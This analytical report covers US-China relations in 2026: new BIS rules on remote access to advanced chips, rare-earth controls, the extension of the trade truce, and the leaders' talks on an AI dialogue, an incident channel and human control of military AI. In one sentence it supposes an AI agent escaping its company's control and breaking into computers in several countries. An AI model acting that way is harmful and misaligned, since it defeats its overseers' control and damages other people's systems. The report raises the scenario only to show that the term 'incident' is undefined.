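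The day before Kress's announcement, BIS issued a rule on remote access to American chips. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

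On 31 May, BIS reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell chips to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. Renting chips remained the obvious way to avoid this requirement.

BIS narrowed it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. The document has two main licence requirements.

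An exporter needs a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

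The other depends on where the chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

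Suppose a Singaporean company wants 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Malaysia and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also because the 1,000 rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is over the threshold. If the company rented out only 500, their combined TPP would be 7.9 million and only the Malaysian requirement would apply. If it rented the developer 500 at each of two linked sites, the total would again be 15.8 million. An American owner would be exempt from the Malaysian requirement but not from the one on renting to Chinese clients.

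That requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese clients after buying the chips. It exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of shopping sites and social media. A Chinese video company could keep using a foreign data centre to pick clips for its viewers, but the requirement would apply if it trained a large language model there.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Chipmakers and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced.

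BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", which matters to operators who had relied on the older view of cloud computing.

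BIS told the press in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, linked the rule to growing pressure on Lutnick and to press reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang. These causes are domestic, and none stems from the Busan meeting.

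Beijing nevertheless treated the rule as a breach of what the leaders had agreed. On 17 November MOFCOM said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". Neither statement cited a particular promise, and the published terms of the truce contain none on AI chips. Beijing's complaint is stronger if the consensus included a general understanding that neither side would impose major new controls. Beijing had made the same complaint about the Affiliates Rule a year earlier, and both times the United States acted shortly before the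 presidents were due to meet. Singapore was more restrained and said it was studying the details and talking to affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

### The argument over selling chips to China

Huang argued in October 2025 that Nvidia needed the Chinese market to pay for research in the United States. The company's later results weaken that argument, because they show little sign of a shortage of research money. Quarterly revenue roughly doubled over the following year, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion, with only a small contribution from China. Unrestricted sales to China would have been much larger, and Huang had valued that market at about $50 billion a year.

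A better argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs with its software, which makes it hard to switch. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, whose products will improve with the extra money and experience. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument in 2025.

Beijing can also limit sales of American chips in China. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and they also controlled imports of the H200. If Beijing lets in only enough American chips to cover what Huawei cannot supply, the sales add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Supporters of sales can answer that the H20 was easy to refuse because it was weak, and that Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on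 a better chip.

Opponents, who include members of Congress from both parties, point to China's shortage of computing power. Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so every H200 lets a Chinese company train or run models that it otherwise could not. BIS made a similar case in November when it explained why Chinese companies should not rent such chips freely, warning that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber-espionage. These dangers exist whether a company rents an H200 in Malaysia or owns one in Shanghai, so the November rule is hard to reconcile with the January policy. If anything, owning is the greater risk, because an American supplier can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot take back one it has sold.

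The administration answers that it licenses both case by case and can refuse dangerous buyers. This approach depends heavily on its ability to tell a Chinese company's commercial work from its military work. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it does so, because BIS keeps individual licence decisions confidential.

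## How the truce was renewed and AI joined the leaders' agenda in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the next APEC summit. They planned a fourth meeting for mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and it was still in force after the Shenzhen meeting. AI also became a regular subject of the leaders' talks during the year, after only a passing mention in one government's account of the Busan meeting.

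### China's side of the bargain

China kept MOFCOM's promise to suspend the October controls, but it did not "effectively eliminate" its older April controls on rare earths, which the White House had announced it would do. In May 2026 the older controls were still tightly restricting some exports, especially of yttrium and scandium, which defence, aerospace and chip companies use, according to BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

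After the Beijing summit, Washington more or less conceded that China's controls were still in place. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on selling equipment and technology for producing rare earths. Washington would hardly have needed that promise if the controls had gone. The October notices on equipment and technology were on hold at the time, so the second concern was presumably about older restrictions or the way Chinese officials handled sales.

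Beijing again described a weaker commitment. MOFCOM left rare earths out of its summary of the summit, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). A Chinese diplomat mentioned only an agreement to study ways to deal with the supply concerns, according to Eastern Mirror's *China says Trump Xi summit opened new phase in ties*.

Rare-earth shipments in November were still "far below" their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report. The report gives no figures, and its claim is hard to reconcile with China's magnet exports, which had already passed their year-earlier level in October 2025. Exports of ordinary magnets may have recovered while those of specialised materials did not. That would be consistent with the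 shortages American companies reported in early 2026, which were worst for yttrium and samarium-cobalt magnets. But without licence figures from MOFCOM, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap is due to refusals, delays or weak demand.

China did better on soybeans, and by November it was on track to buy the 25 million tonnes it had promised for 2026. It had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, which the White House puts at $17 billion a year. China made that pledge at the Beijing summit, so falling short of it does not breach the Busan terms, but Bessent raised both pledges when he discussed China's record in September.

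Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China is moving slowly on purpose. The Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", he said, because they have learned their lesson. Holding back some concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington takes a harder line.

### American restraint, and the tariffs

The United States kept the Affiliates Rule suspended and, in January, opened the way to H200 sales. The evidence that it held back other technology restrictions to protect the truce is only circumstantial. AsiaOne links the administration's drive to close loopholes in the chip controls to Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026, which suggests that the administration had been more lenient until then. But a domestic scandal ended that leniency, and a desire to sell chips could explain it just as well as a desire to protect the truce.

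Washington showed little restraint in other areas. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several measures from around the time of the Beijing meeting. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered its companies not to comply. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. None of these actions was a new export control, and the truce survived them.

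The tariff half of the truce changed in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's fentanyl and "reciprocal" tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Washington had cut or put on hold these tariffs in Busan. Trump turned to other trade laws, but he could no longer bring back the higher reciprocal rates simply by letting the truce expire. The ruling did not affect the Affiliates Rule, because BIS issues its controls under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

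Export controls therefore make up more of what each side stands to lose. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Scott Kennedy of CSIS also saw the dispute's focus moving from tariffs to export controls. Tariffs remained a smaller part of the agenda. In September the two governments agreed to pursue lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mainly consumer goods entering the United States and farm products entering China, but they had not completed the cuts by the Shenzhen meeting.

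### Two more months

Trump and Xi did not settle the extension in Beijing. Asked on the flight home whether they had agreed to extend the tariff truce, Trump replied, "It wasn't brought up" (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026).

Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, after meeting He Lifeng at the start of Xi's state visit to Washington. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the two had explored a "bigger deal" in place of "a series of smaller things", but Bessent would not commit to finishing one by the new deadline. MOFCOM said the extra time would let both sides evaluate how they had carried out their arrangement, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The extension also gave the leaders one more chance to meet before the deadline, at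 the Miami summit a few weeks earlier.

The agencies then changed the dates in their own rules. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November. MOFCOM extended its pause on the October controls the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended by two months its suspension of the export control listings of 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of its near-ban on selling gallium and certain other materials to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

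No government has repealed anything, so each measure comes back when its suspension ends, unless the agency behind it acts first.

| Measure | Suspension ends | What then returns |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule (BIS) | 10 January 2027 | Entity List restrictions on foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties |
| October controls (MOFCOM) | 10 January 2027 | All six notices, including licences for some goods made outside China |
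| Controls on 16 American organisations (MOFCOM) | Two months from 10 November 2026 | A ban on sending them dual-use goods |
| Second clause of Notice 46 (MOFCOM) | 27 January 2027 | Refusal in principle of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for American buyers, and stricter checks on graphite |

The later date for gallium carries over from the separate end dates that MOFCOM set in 2025. The ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed.

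If the truce lapsed, controls would be tighter than in October 2025, because most of the October controls had not taken effect when the leaders met in Busan and all their starting dates have now passed. Unless MOFCOM set new dates, a Japanese factory selling motors with Chinese dysprosium to Mexico could need a licence immediately. Under the US Affiliates Rule, suppliers would again have to trace the owners of their foreign customers. BIS could also bring back an amended version of the rule, as it says it will consider the public comments in future rulemaking.

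The leaders announced no decision on any of this in Shenzhen. They met for an hour, three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump told Xi "we are never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Six days before the leaders met, officials held the first meeting of the Board of Trade by video. The board was set up after the Beijing summit to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. But Beijing left the truce, rare earths and chip controls out of its account of the leaders' meeting, and Bessent described the trade talks as "robust" without giving specifics. Before the meeting, Kennedy thought the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

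### From "good potential" to an incident channel

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned AI once in its account of the Busan meeting. Xi listed it among several areas with "good potential" for cooperation, such as anti-money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House did not mention AI in its fact sheet on the deal.

AI became a more prominent subject in Beijing, but only according to Trump. He told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When a reporter asked what kind, he said "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", and when a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered "Could be". The White House fact sheet on that summit does not mention AI either.

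Both governments first put a commitment in writing in September, in separate but nearly identical statements. They agreed to set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which differ slightly on timing. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

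They also differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" throughout.

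Some commentators compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be before either side used the channel, or what they would tell each other. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that then broke into computers in several countries, Washington could decide under the published wording that this was not an "incident" and tell Beijing nothing. Beijing could do the same if a Chinese company were responsible. Neither government is obliged to use the channel, but it can still be useful without a definition because officials at least know whom to call.

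There is less in writing about Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said the two leaders had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

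No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Bessent's wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". If the understanding covers any decision, a drone could not choose a target on its own, but if it covers only the launch of major operations, each military could automate almost everything that follows. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

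China's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general, and Xi had used similar language in Washington two months earlier. Trump vowed in his speech to APEC members in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that "we have to be careful", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The guardrails he has in mind therefore do not include an international regulator.

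### Whether the truce made the AI talks possible

The truce helped bring the leaders together. Trump had threatened to cancel the Busan meeting over the October controls, and it is hard to imagine three summits in 2026 if those controls and his 100% tariff had taken effect. The truce and AI talks also shared negotiators. Bessent, who negotiated the extension with He Lifeng, worked on the AI channel during the same round of meetings in September.

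The truce cannot explain why AI became more prominent during 2026. Its export-control terms were the same in May and September, yet the White House left AI out of its May fact sheet and announced an AI dialogue in its September one. Much had changed outside the trade talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes "weeks of growing calls" for stricter AI regulation from prominent figures in technology and politics before the September announcement. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks.

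The two countries had also discussed AI without a truce. American and Chinese officials held talks on its risks in Geneva in May 2024, while the Biden administration was restricting chip exports. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that agreement in writing, which makes it firmer than anything Bessent reported from Shenzhen, though narrower.

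The most likely explanation is that advances in AI gave both governments a reason to talk, and the truce gave them regular meetings at which to do so. The Shenzhen meeting offers some support for this, because the leaders discussed AI even though the remote-access rule took effect that day and MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures. But the truce was still in force, so the meeting was not a full test. If the truce lapsed in January and the incident channel still went ahead, that would be much better evidence that the AI talks can continue without it.

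### Judgements of who gained

Most of the analysts Reuters interviewed after Shenzhen thought Xi had done better than Trump. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said Beijing had achieved its goal, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pointed to the American stance on Taiwan and the easing of the "technology embargo", and concluded that the United States had "gained nothing" strategically.

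That conclusion is too strong if it covers trade. The October controls stayed suspended, and China bought the soybeans and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. Wang's point about technology has also weakened, since China has ordered few H200s and the November rule closed off much of the computing power its companies had been renting abroad. Her case is stronger on rare earths, where Washington twice announced relief that was slow to reach American buyers of yttrium and scandium.

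Trivium China's Even Rogers Pay judged the Shenzhen meeting by a lower standard. She said the easy agreements had already been made, and that just keeping relations steady was "a significant step" so soon after the Huang scandal and the midterm elections, in which Trump's party had lost control of Congress. Shen expected the Miami summit to bring stability rather than progress, and thought that was enough. Stability without progress suits Beijing better than Washington as long as the April controls remain, because China can ration the scarcest materials without breaking the truce as MOFCOM describes it.
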